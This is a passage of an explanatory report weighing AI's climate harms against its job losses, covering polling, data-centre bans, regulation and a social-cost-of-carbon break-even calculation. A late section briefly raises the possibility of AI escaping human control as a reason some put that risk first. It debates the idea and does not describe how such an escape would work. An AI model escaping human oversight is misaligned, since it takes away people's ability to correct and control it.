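Authorities have examined the ties between cloud companies and AI developers but have found them hard to review under merger law. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and some partners gained access to confidential technical and business information. Staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for rivals to get computing power, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. In March, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

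Courts and regulators have gone further against the companies' older businesses. In September 2025, a US court that had found Google's search monopoly illegal banned exclusive distribution deals, including deals for its Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with search. The CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition in British cloud services was not working well and recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft under new digital-market powers. The European Commission began investigating the two companies' cloud services that November. In December it began examining whether Meta's WhatsApp rules unfairly exclude other companies' AI assistants.

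Merger policy became somewhat friendlier to companies in 2026, though the changes are not specific to AI. The Justice Department introduced a faster merger review that lawyers see as a business-friendly break with the previous administration, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. A Supreme Court decision made the FTC answerable to the White House much as the Justice Department is, Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports. Draft European guidelines would give more weight to a merger's potential efficiencies, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*.

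Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, announced by November 2026, will show how authorities treat deals between different layers of the industry. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models. The purchase would hardly change the concentration index for chips, because Hugging Face does not make any. The concern would be that Nvidia could steer developers towards models and software that work best on its own hardware, which would weaken one of the main sources of competition in AI.

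## What the public fears and what governments have done

Americans have become more worried about AI's effects on both the environment and jobs. In surveys that list AI's possible harms, job loss comes at or near the top. When the subject is data centres, people more often mention electricity bills. Pollsters have rarely asked people to choose between the climate and jobs. Governments have acted mainly on data centres, while most measures to help workers harmed by AI are still proposals.

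### Separate polls on the environment and jobs

In July 2026, 53 per cent of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 per cent in 2025, according to Labow's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026). The AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute interviewed 3,424 people for the poll. Its margin of error was 2.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 38 to 60 per cent. Democrats account for much of the overall increase, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (2026).

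People in the 2025 poll worried more about AI than about other industries known for high emissions, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. Data centres cause about half a per cent of the world's fossil emissions, so people were not ranking industries by how much they emit.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 and found that 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 53 per cent of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, as Konduparty reported.

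In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 65 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 54 per cent saw a high risk of rising economic inequality (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). More people, 73 per cent, were worried about hacking. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk to jobs, but only 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of rising inequality, compared with 66 per cent of Democrats. About two-thirds of respondents opposed building new data centres in the country.

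### Why these figures cannot be ranked

Two of these polls give the same figure, 53 per cent, for high concern about the environment and for fear of a job loss in the household, but the two fears are not necessarily equal. The environmental figure counts only people who chose one of the two strongest answers. In 2025 the same question gave 41 per cent by that measure but 72 per cent when EPIC included people who were somewhat concerned. The jobs question covered only the respondent's household, and people with secure jobs can still worry about other people's jobs.

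Even with identical wording, the share of people who call a harm a high risk would not show which harm they consider most serious. Suppose that 65 people out of 100 call job loss a high risk and 53 say the same of environmental damage. If all 53 are also among the 65, and each thinks the environmental damage would be worse, then a majority puts the environment first even though more people called job loss a high risk. People can also think a harm likely but bearable, or unlikely but grave. Only 33 per cent of respondents in the ABC poll saw a high risk of human extinction, but few respondents would consider extinction less serious than hacking.

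### Surveys that ask people to choose

The largest survey to list many harms together comes from Anthropic (2026), which has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov showed 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms and asked which ones concerned them. Job loss came first in every state, with 64 per cent nationally, followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent). Any environmental harm on the list therefore came fourth at best. Respondents could pick as many harms as they liked, so the results show how common each concern was, not which one people would put first. The survey also predates much of the 2026 rise in environmental concern.

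In a Politico poll that asked for the biggest concern, higher electricity costs came first with 29 per cent, followed by blackouts with 24 and job loss with 21, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. The top two concerns both come from electricity demand, but neither is a climate concern, since a household that fears a higher bill might be happy for its power to come from coal.

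Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used a stricter method. Around the start of February 2026, 3,034 people saw random pairs of statements about data centres near homes and chose the more concerning one in each pair. A statement's score is the percentage of its pairings in which people chose it.

| Statement about data centres | Pairings won (%) |
|---|---|
| They drive up utility costs for nearby families | 64 |
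| They can overload the grid and cause outages | 59 |
| They don't provide long-term jobs to offset those AI eliminates | 58 |
| They benefit large technology companies more than the community | 53 |
| They can increase air pollution if they run on fossil fuels | 51 |

Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so it had no obvious reason to want such a low score for pollution. But the researchers must have tested weaker statements that they left out, because all 11 published scores are above 50 per cent. Every pairing has one winner, so the average across all statements should be about 50. None of the 11 statements mentions climate change, and the one on pollution is about families' health.

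Answers to a separate question in the same research suggest that people care more about the source of power than this ranking implies. If a nearby data centre ran mainly on wind or solar power, 53 per cent would support it and 28 per cent would oppose it. With coal or gas, support was 31 per cent and opposition 47 per cent.

When Public First asked Americans what sort of data centre they would choose to build, water use mattered more to them than permanent jobs (*The opposition to data centers*, 2026). Chapman University's yearly survey of fears came closer to comparing the economy with the climate. In October 2026 it found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). But most climate change has nothing to do with AI, so the survey doesn't show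 how much Americans fear AI's own effect on the climate.

### What opposition to a data centre means

In March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a survey of 1,000 adults. Fewer, 53 per cent, opposed a nuclear power station there. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found 49 per cent opposed to a data centre. Much of the gap between the two surveys is probably because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed one.

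Changes within one poll series are therefore more informative than differences between pollsters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* puts opposition at 61 per cent among 1,320 adults in June and July, up 12 points in four months.

Gallup asked 2,054 adults in April to explain their view of data centres in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18 per cent who mentioned water and 18 per cent who mentioned energy. Another 16 per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Gallup describes the opposition as mostly environmental, but someone who says data centres use too much electricity could be worried about emissions, bills or blackouts.

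Other surveys found more concern about money. In one survey of 6,872 registered voters, 67 per cent cited rising energy bills, 59 per cent said the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations, and about half were concerned about the local environment, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026).

The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere estimated statistically which beliefs drive Americans' opinions of data centres, since people do not always know this themselves. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a data centre would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life in their area. People who expected lower prices were 36 points more likely to support a data centre than people who expected higher prices. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity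 prices* (2026) reports that this difference fell by about half after Ansolabehere adjusted for the other beliefs. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. But "quality of life" is so broad that people's answers may partly reflect whether they want a data centre in their area at all.

Some opposition is about AI itself. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, describes an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. People judged the other facilities on their own advantages and drawbacks, but judged data centres by their opinion of the AI industry. In Annenberg's results, however, 60 per cent of regular AI users opposed a local data centre, nearly the same as the 64 per cent of people who never used AI, even though regular users were much less negative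 about AI's effect on the country. Views of AI also stayed flat while opposition rose by 12 points. Dislike of AI may explain why data centres are less popular than warehouses, but the rise in opposition in 2026 probably came from worries about the sites.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually hostile to data centres. TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds* reports that only 26 per cent of Americans supported building more in a Public First survey of 15 countries. Support was about a third in Britain, Germany and France, 65 per cent in India and 74 per cent in Nigeria. Fear of losing jobs is more widespread across countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that it was among the most common fears about AI in the same survey, along with loss of human control and misuse.

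Concern about AI job losses can be high in a country where data centres are less controversial than in the United States. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 69 per cent of British workers were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses and 57 per cent of the public expected widespread unemployment. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 63 per cent of Americans would regard a neighbouring data centre as bad news, while the share in European countries is only a third to a half as large. Campaigners are trying to build opposition in Europe, and Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced protests in many countries there for 6 and 7 November, with a call for an immediate halt to large data centres.

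### Bans, unions and the midterms

By May 2026, more than 50 US counties had banned new data centres, nearly always temporarily. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) also reports at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021. Bills for statewide bans were before at least 18 legislatures, though many had stalled. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month ban, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a data centre planned at a closed paper mill. By the summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

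Support for bans is less settled than these numbers suggest. In a YouGov survey of 2,187 people in March, Clark and colleagues found that 35 per cent supported a national ban, 20 per cent opposed it and 45 per cent were unsure. About 10 per cent supported both some kind of ban and a data centre in their own county, so they may not have understood what a ban would do. Public support does not explain where bans pass. Texas and Michigan had similar support for a state ban, but one county in Texas had a ban, compared with 12 in Michigan.

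In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause on building data centres. Masley leaves Sanders out of a history of the environmental panic because he talks about data centres mostly in terms of the risks of AI itself. Sanders has also warned about job losses and the wealth that AI could bring to a few owners. A pause appeals to people with different aims, and winning one would not satisfy them all. Clean power, for example, could meet an environmentalist's objection but would not address Sanders's concerns.

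Unions have conflicting interests. Building-trades unions generally support data centres because their members wire and plumb them. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* lists well-paid union jobs among the benefits that appeal most to the public. Unions that represent office, transport or media workers have more reason to fear the AI that the finished sites will run. The California Labor Federation sponsored a bill to stop employers relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025.

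The Trump administration has told federal agencies to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, as Volcovici and Lange reported in June. In a July poll, 53 per cent of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33 per cent of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses and on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It expects strong AI legislation to become much more likely, although President Trump could still refuse to sign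 it.

### Which measures are in force

| Measure | Main concern | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Antalya AI pledge | Emissions and water | Voluntary, open for signature |
| EU reporting by data centres | Energy and water use | In force since 2024 |
| Energy records under the EU AI Act | Energy used by models | In force since August 2025 |
| Irish renewable-power rule for new data centres | Emissions | Adopted in December 2025 |
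| Virginia's clean electricity law | Emissions | In force since 2020 |
| US notice of mass layoffs | Job loss | In force since 1989 |
| New York's question about automation in layoff notices | Job loss | In force since March 2025 |
| US reporting of AI-related layoffs | Job loss | Bill in Congress |
| US wage insurance for older workers | Lower pay after job loss | Closed to new groups of workers since 2022 |
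| US tax on AI or robots | Job loss and inequality | Proposal |

### The Antalya pledge

Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' technology agency, launched the Antalya AI pledge at the COP31 climate talks on 16 November 2026. ITU (2026) announced that signatories "commit to measurable actions". The text of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* is weaker. Signatories agree to use more low-emission power, choose efficient cooling, and support better assessment of AI's environmental impact, but these aims are voluntary and "create no new obligations".

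Governments can make further voluntary commitments by ticking boxes in an annex. These include asking AI providers to disclose energy and environmental data, and gradually requiring AI infrastructure to run on zero- or low-emission energy. Signatories are due to review progress at each year's climate talks until 2030.

The COP31 AI pledge had 90 endorsers at its launch, including nine countries, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea signed, but the other countries were small, and the United States did not attend the talks. Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign. The companies that run most of the world's largest data centres have therefore not signed, though they can join until the next talks at the end of 2027.

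Amazon declined to comment on the pledge and pointed to its own new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65 per cent between 2019 and 2030. If Amazon met this target but used more than 2.9 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019 (1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9), its emissions from electricity would still rise.

### Disclosure and clean-power laws

European Union law already requires more than the pledge does. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use, water use and share of renewable power every year. The public sees only totals for countries and the EU, so a town cannot use these figures to check a nearby data centre. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much energy a model used, or an estimate of it. They give the record to regulators on request but need not publish it.

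California's 2023 climate disclosure law requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions, starting in 2026. Large technology companies already publish their total emissions. The law does not require them to report AI's emissions separately or to give figures for each data centre, which is the information researchers lack.

Clean-power rules can change emissions directly. Ireland's energy regulator ruled in December 2025 that new data centres must get renewable electricity equal to at least 80 per cent of their yearly demand from new Irish projects, with up to six years to comply. Because the projects must be new, data centres cannot meet this requirement by buying cheap certificates from old dams, but yearly matching still allows a site to run on gas at night. Virginia requires its largest utility, Dominion, to supply only carbon-free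 electricity by 2045. The requirement applies to the utility, so it does little about gas plants that data centres build for themselves.

Utility regulators have gone furthest on electricity bills, by setting special tariffs for large users. Labow reports that in July's AP-NORC poll, most Americans in both parties supported making data centres pay for grid upgrades and use clean energy.

### Measures for workers

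Since 1989, US employers with at least 100 workers have generally had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. New York now also asks them whether automation contributed. Employers report this themselves and may prefer to blame the economy. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the federal government. Layoff notices and counts would reveal little of the harm seen so far, because the loss of office jobs comes mostly from employers who stopped hiring.

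Governments already fund retraining, but its record is mixed. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017), a randomised evaluation of federal programmes for adults and displaced workers, found that personal help from staff raised earnings, but that access to money for training did not do so within 30 months. Training also cannot help much if nobody knows which jobs AI will leave to people in five years.

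Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one for less money. A US programme for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose salary fell from $60,000 to $48,000 would reach that limit, which is about an eighth of the $84,000 that a long-serving worker earning $60,000 typically loses after a layoff. Even so, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that people who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. To extend the programme to AI, Congress would have to reopen it and either decide how to prove that AI caused a job loss or cover everyone. It would not help graduates who have never been hired, because they have no earlier wage to insure.

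Taxes could raise money for any of these programmes. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Employers may therefore automate some work only because of the tax difference. The "robot tax" that Sanders has proposed would require a legal definition of AI, but narrowing this difference would not. A tax on AI computing would discourage electricity use and raise money for workers. But it would fall as heavily on wind-powered data centres as on gas-powered ones, and it would also apply to a hospital that used AI to read scans without dismissing anyone.

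## Ranking climate harm against economic harm

By one standard calculation, a year of carbon emissions from the world's data centres, at the level forecast for 2035, would do as much damage as AI displacing 400,000 to 800,000 American workers. This range is an illustration, not a forecast of job losses, and plausible changes to the value placed on a tonne of carbon dioxide or to what a layoff costs a worker can move it several-fold.

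### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists project population, output and emissions far into the future, use a climate model to calculate the warming, and estimate the damage to health, farming, property and so on. They convert that damage into today's money, then repeat the calculation with slightly higher emissions. The difference in damage, divided by the extra tonnes, is the social cost.

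EPA's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024) gives the central value from the agency's 2023 report, $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The value rises to $230 for 2030 and $270 for 2040, because later emissions add to warming that is already worse and affect a larger economy.

Much depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 2 per cent a year, $1,000 of damage in a century counts as $138 today. At 3 per cent it counts as $52. The EPA builds its rate from two parts:

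discount rate = impatience + (weight on income differences × growth in consumption)

The discount rate applied to future climate damage has two parts. One is impatience, the ethical choice to give people's losses less weight simply because they happen later. The other reflects an expectation that later generations will be richer and will miss a dollar less. The EPA's central estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide use a starting rate of 2 per cent, which gives $230 for emissions in 2030. Starting at 2.5 per cent lowers that figure to $140, and starting at 1.5 per cent raises it to $380.

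Other estimates of the social cost of carbon differ even more. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, adjusted the published estimates to match experts' views of how such models should work. They found a mean of $283, with a 90 per cent range of $32 to $874. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* gives $84 for 2025 in the standard DICE model, and $61 if AI brings modest growth and helps people adapt to a hotter climate.

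Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 per tonne. Earlier studies had mostly compared warm and cool years within individual countries. Bilal and Känzig used swings in global temperature, which track extreme weather more closely, and found that 1°C of warming eventually cuts world output by more than 20 per cent. *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages* (Owen and Schneider, 2026) describes this as a challenge to the conventional approach. However, there is only one global temperature record, so it is hard to separate the effect of a warm year from that of an oil shock or a financial crisis at about the same time.

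The US government's estimate of the social cost of carbon has changed with each administration. The journalist Friedman reports that it was $42 under President Obama, less than $5 in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and used higher discount rates. In May 2025 the White House stopped maintaining a uniform estimate. Its *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) cites the order's complaint that the calculation has "a poor basis in empirical science". The estimate is uncertain, but the true value could be higher as well as lower, and this uncertainty does not justify a value of zero.

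### The break-even number

At the EPA's value of $190, the 350 million tonnes that the IEA's April forecast gives for 2035 would cost:

350 million tonnes × $190 ≈ $66 billion

On the jobs side, the long-serving men whom Davis and von Wachter studied lost 1.4 to 2.8 years of pay after a mass layoff, or $84,000 to $168,000 on a salary of $60,000. The harms are therefore equal at:

$66 billion ÷ $168,000 ≈ 400,000 workers

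$66 billion ÷ $84,000 ≈ 800,000 workers

These are workers newly displaced each year, not the total number out of work. The calculation assigns all the harm to the year of the emissions or layoffs, although emissions cause damage for centuries and layoffs reduce pay for decades. American employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in an ordinary year, so AI would have to increase that number by 2 to 4 per cent.

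| Social cost of carbon | $ per tonne | Damage from 350 million tonnes ($ billion) | Break-even, workers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | under 5 | under 2 | under 21,000 |
| DICE with modest AI growth, 2025 | 61 | 21 | 130,000 to 250,000 |
| EPA, 2020 emissions | 190 | 66 | 400,000 to 800,000 |
| Moore and colleagues, mean | 283 | 99 | 590,000 to 1.2 million |
| Bilal and Känzig | 1,200 | 420 | 2.5 to 5 million |

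### Changing the other inputs

The $190 figure is too low for emissions in 2035. The EPA tells analysts to use the value for the year of emission, which would be about $250 in 2020 dollars. American prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, so that is about $310 in today's money. This raises the damage to $109 billion and the break-even to between 650,000 and 1.3 million workers.

Counting only AI's emissions, rather than those of all data centres, lowers the estimate of climate harm. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* projects 68.7 million tonnes of emissions from AI-oriented sites in 2030. At the EPA's $230 per tonne, those emissions would cost about $16 billion, which equals the lost pay of 94,000 to 188,000 workers. This comparison is fairer in that it no longer sets all data centres' emissions against jobs lost only to AI, but it leaves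 out emissions from making the chips.

The basic calculation also discounts the two harms at different rates. Davis and von Wachter discounted lost pay at 5 per cent a year, while the EPA's central value for carbon starts from 2 per cent. If a worker lost the same amount every year for 20 years, discounting pay at 2 per cent as well would raise the total loss by about 30 per cent. The break-even would fall to between 300,000 and 600,000 workers.

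The type of worker displaced affects the break-even more than any of these corrections. A graduate who starts work in a recession loses about $25,000 over a decade, much less than a long-serving employee loses after a layoff. If everyone AI displaced were a graduate who lost that much, the break-even would be 2.7 million people a year.

The same method gives a rough comparison for the present. AI-focused sites emitted about 67 million tonnes in 2025, which would cost $14 billion at $210 a tonne. If AI caused the entire US shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, and each missing job cost one graduate $25,000, the total would be $37.5 billion, or about $11 billion for each year since April 2023. AI probably caused only part of the shortfall, but some of those affected may lose far more than $25,000. On current evidence, neither harm is clearly larger.

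Displacement could reach the break-even range without being dramatic. Acemoglu's cautious forecast, in which AI takes over 4.6 per cent of tasks in a decade, would correspond to roughly 740,000 American jobs a year if employment fell in proportion. Employment probably would not fall that much, because companies can give people other tasks or wait for them to leave, so far fewer workers would suffer the loss that follows a layoff.

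### What the money figures hide

A displaced worker's lost wages can be another person's gain. If an insurer replaces claims staff with AI, some of their former pay may go to customers as lower premiums and some to shareholders as profit. If such gains offset two-thirds of the lost pay, society's net loss is the remaining third, and the break-even triples to between 1.2 and 2.4 million workers. Carbon damage has no matching gain because nobody receives the value of a harvest lost to drought, though a company may save money by burning gas instead of buying cleaner power.

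Subtracting gains from losses in this way treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Many economists instead give a dollar less weight the richer its owner is. Under one common rule, a dollar matters ten times as much to a clerk earning $50,000 as to a shareholder earning $500,000, so the shareholder's gain cancels only a tenth of an equal loss to the clerk. The same rule also gives climate damage more weight, because much of it falls on people in poor countries.

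The basic comparison also weighs worldwide climate damage against Americans' pay. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that an earlier version of Bilal and Känzig's study put the social cost at $1,056 a tonne worldwide but $211 for the United States alone. If Americans bear the same one-fifth of the $66 billion, their share is about $13 billion, and the break-even drops to between 80,000 and 160,000 workers. Counting only American losses therefore strengthens the case for putting jobs first, but it leaves out four-fifths of the climate damage.

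If the comparison includes workers worldwide, measuring their losses in dollars gives less weight to those in poorer countries. For a call-centre worker in Manila who earns $6,000 a year, 1.4 years' lost pay comes to $8,400, a tenth of the American's loss. Yet losing a job may be harder to survive in a country with less public support.

Governments can compensate a displaced worker who is alive and easy to identify, and can tax the people who gained. They have no reliable way to pay a farmer in 2100 for a failed harvest, which is a strong reason to prevent emissions instead of planning to make up for them later. But compensation helps workers only if they receive it, and the United States has closed its wage insurance programme to new groups of workers.

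Both money figures also leave out important harms. The EPA calls all estimates of the social cost of carbon partial because they omit many kinds of climate damage. The figure for lost pay doesn't include effects on health or on workers' children. Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* cites research on Canadian children whose fathers lost a job when the children were 11 to 14, which found that they earned 9 per cent less than their peers as young adults.

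### Why the harms rise and fall together

Emissions and job losses both depend on how much people use AI. Companies plan to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and one of the few markets large enough to repay that spending is work that employers now pay people to do. Job losses therefore become more likely if AI use grows enough to need the projected electricity.

The link is loose, because displacing a worker may take little electricity. An office worker who runs AI agents all day uses about 550 kilowatt-hours a year. Suppose that replacing the worker altogether takes ten times as much:

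5,500 kilowatt-hours × 430 grams ≈ 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year

At $230 a tonne, the carbon damage from the computing that replaces one experienced worker is about $540 a year, or less than $11,000 over 20 years, compared with at least $84,000 in lost pay. One per cent of the electricity that the IEA expects AI-focused sites to use in 2030 would be enough to replace about 850,000 workers in this way. When AI displaces an experienced worker, the lost pay is therefore probably much larger than the carbon damage. Total carbon damage can still exceed total lost pay because much AI use, such as making videos or summarising search results, displaces few people.

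Faster growth also raises both AI's benefits and its climate costs. In *AI worsens climate change*, climate costs offset about a fifth of AI's economic gains if AI resembles earlier computing, and about a quarter if it starts a new industrial revolution. The best carbon tax in the model would protect most of the gains, reducing those shares to 3.6 and 1.1 per cent. But the model has a single representative household, so it cannot show whether any of the gains reach the people whose wages fall.

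If investment collapsed, companies would build fewer data centres and sell fewer AI services, so both harms would shrink, but some effects would remain. In KQED's *Does AI Have to Be Bad News for the Planet?*, the energy economist Meghan Busse says of new gas plants that "things that exist tend to get used". Employers could also keep using already-trained models, so many displaced workers would not get their jobs back.

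The next table uses a carbon value of $250 a tonne. It uses a loss of $168,000 per displaced worker for the boom and the collapse, since both could bring high unemployment, and $84,000 for steady growth. The numbers of displaced workers and the emissions after a collapse are invented.

| Scenario for 2035 | Emissions (million tonnes) | Carbon damage ($ billion) | Workers displaced that year | Lost pay ($ billion) |
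|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads fast and replaces much office work | 500 | 125 | 2 million | 336 |
| AI grows steadily and mostly assists workers | 350 | 88 | 500,000 | 42 |
| Investment collapses but gas plants keep running | 200 | 50 | 100,000 | 17 |

Lost pay is the larger harm only when AI replaces much office work. A collapse would also eliminate jobs in construction and finance, and savers would lose money, but the table doesn't include these losses. Forecasts of job losses vary far more than the IEA's emissions forecasts, so new evidence about employment is more likely to change the ranking than a better estimate of data centres' electricity use.

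### Putting the climate first

Campaigners and scholars who put the climate first stress that emissions are hard to undo and that companies are choosing their power plants now. Jennie Stephens, a climate justice professor who wrote about Ireland's data centres in The Irish Times, argues that even those that run on renewable power strain energy systems and worsen energy poverty. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) adds that wind and solar farms built for AI do not replace existing fossil power, so a huge effort would bring no progress.

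These critics also reject the division between climate and economic harm. Vanderbauwhede cites a report in which British actuaries predict a 50 per cent fall in economic output at 2.5°C of warming. That is about 20 per cent per degree, close to Bilal and Känzig's estimate. At that rate, the 0.0039°C of warming from 25 years of data-centre emissions at the 2035 level would eventually cost about 0.08 per cent of world output, or roughly $90 billion a year at today's output.

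The high damage estimates, however, apply to every tonne, whatever its source. Busse is less worried about new demand for electricity than about new demand for steel, cement or flights, because the world already knows how to produce electricity cleanly. She thinks demand from AI could even help get batteries and nuclear plants built faster, but only if companies choose clean power over gas.

In *Mapping the AI and environment debate*, Masley suspects that AI will be good for the environment overall but calls himself "pretty unsure". He calculates that data centres would offset their peak emissions if the internet and AI together cut the world's emissions by 1 per cent. That calculation counts savings from older services such as online maps in AI's favour, so it is little help in judging whether the new data centres are worth their emissions.

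### Putting jobs and income first

The case for putting the economy first is that losing a job can reduce a person's income for 20 years, and that AI might do this to millions of people within a decade. Twenty-five years of data-centre emissions would raise the world's temperature by a few thousandths of a degree. Governments also have fewer tools for dealing with job loss than for cutting emissions.

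Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn’t inevitable* (2025) takes a cautious version of this view, suggesting that AI's effects on work and creativity "may be at least as disruptive as changes to the planet". It asks how much change of both kinds a society should accept in return for AI.

Labour economists have supplied most of the evidence for putting jobs first, but their work doesn't settle the ranking. The American payroll study and the Danish study differ in their findings, and Davis and von Wachter measured what layoffs cost, not how many AI will cause. The argument therefore depends on a forecast that AI agents will soon replace workers faster than chatbots did, and employment data do not yet confirm it.

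### Treating both as results of concentrated power

Some critics think that ranking the harms misses their common cause. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that people who campaign against economic injustice and corporate consolidation must take on the AI industry. The institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* makes the argument with local examples. It cites an Indiana utility's finding that data centres create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries, and notes that states are returning to fossil fuels to supply them.

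The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) describes a policy that causes both kinds of harm. The federal government has ordered old coal, oil and gas plants to delay their retirement. *AI First* estimates that customers could pay an extra $3 billion if the government did this for every such plant due to close. They would also be exposed to more pollution, while the power would go to AI companies.

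This view explains why the same companies appear in disputes about power plants, layoffs and monopoly. But reducing their power might not reduce either harm. Automation can lower labour's share of income even in a competitive market. Ten smaller developers could burn as much gas as one large one, and might use more electricity if each trained its own models. Limits on corporate power could make it easier to pass a carbon price or wage insurance, but governments would still need those policies.

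### Putting misuse or loss of control first

Other people think neither the climate nor jobs should come first, because AI could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. Masley, who doubts the environmental case against data centres, calls AI risk "real and serious". People who put jobs first can therefore only partly rely on him, since jobs are not his main worry.

The argument rests on the size of the possible harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5 per cent. In a world of 8 billion people, even a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction would mean 8 million expected deaths, far worse than the harms in either table.

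Critics reply that the conclusion depends entirely on such a probability, and nobody has good data for it. AI Now Institute's *Featured Work* describes how Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and points to established methods of risk assessment. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Misuse is a stronger reason than extinction to put other risks first, because investigators can study actual cyberattacks and fraud. None of this changes how climate and economic harm rank against each other, but it weakens the claim that either should dominate public concern.

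### Whether worry about the environment crowds out worry about jobs

People often complain that talk of AI's electricity and water use distracts from its economic effects. Stephens makes the reverse complaint, that pressure to learn AI tools distracts people from ecological harm. Either complaint is right only if attention to one problem reduces attention to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Even if such talk increases investment in AI, that doesn't prove it reduces work on other problems.

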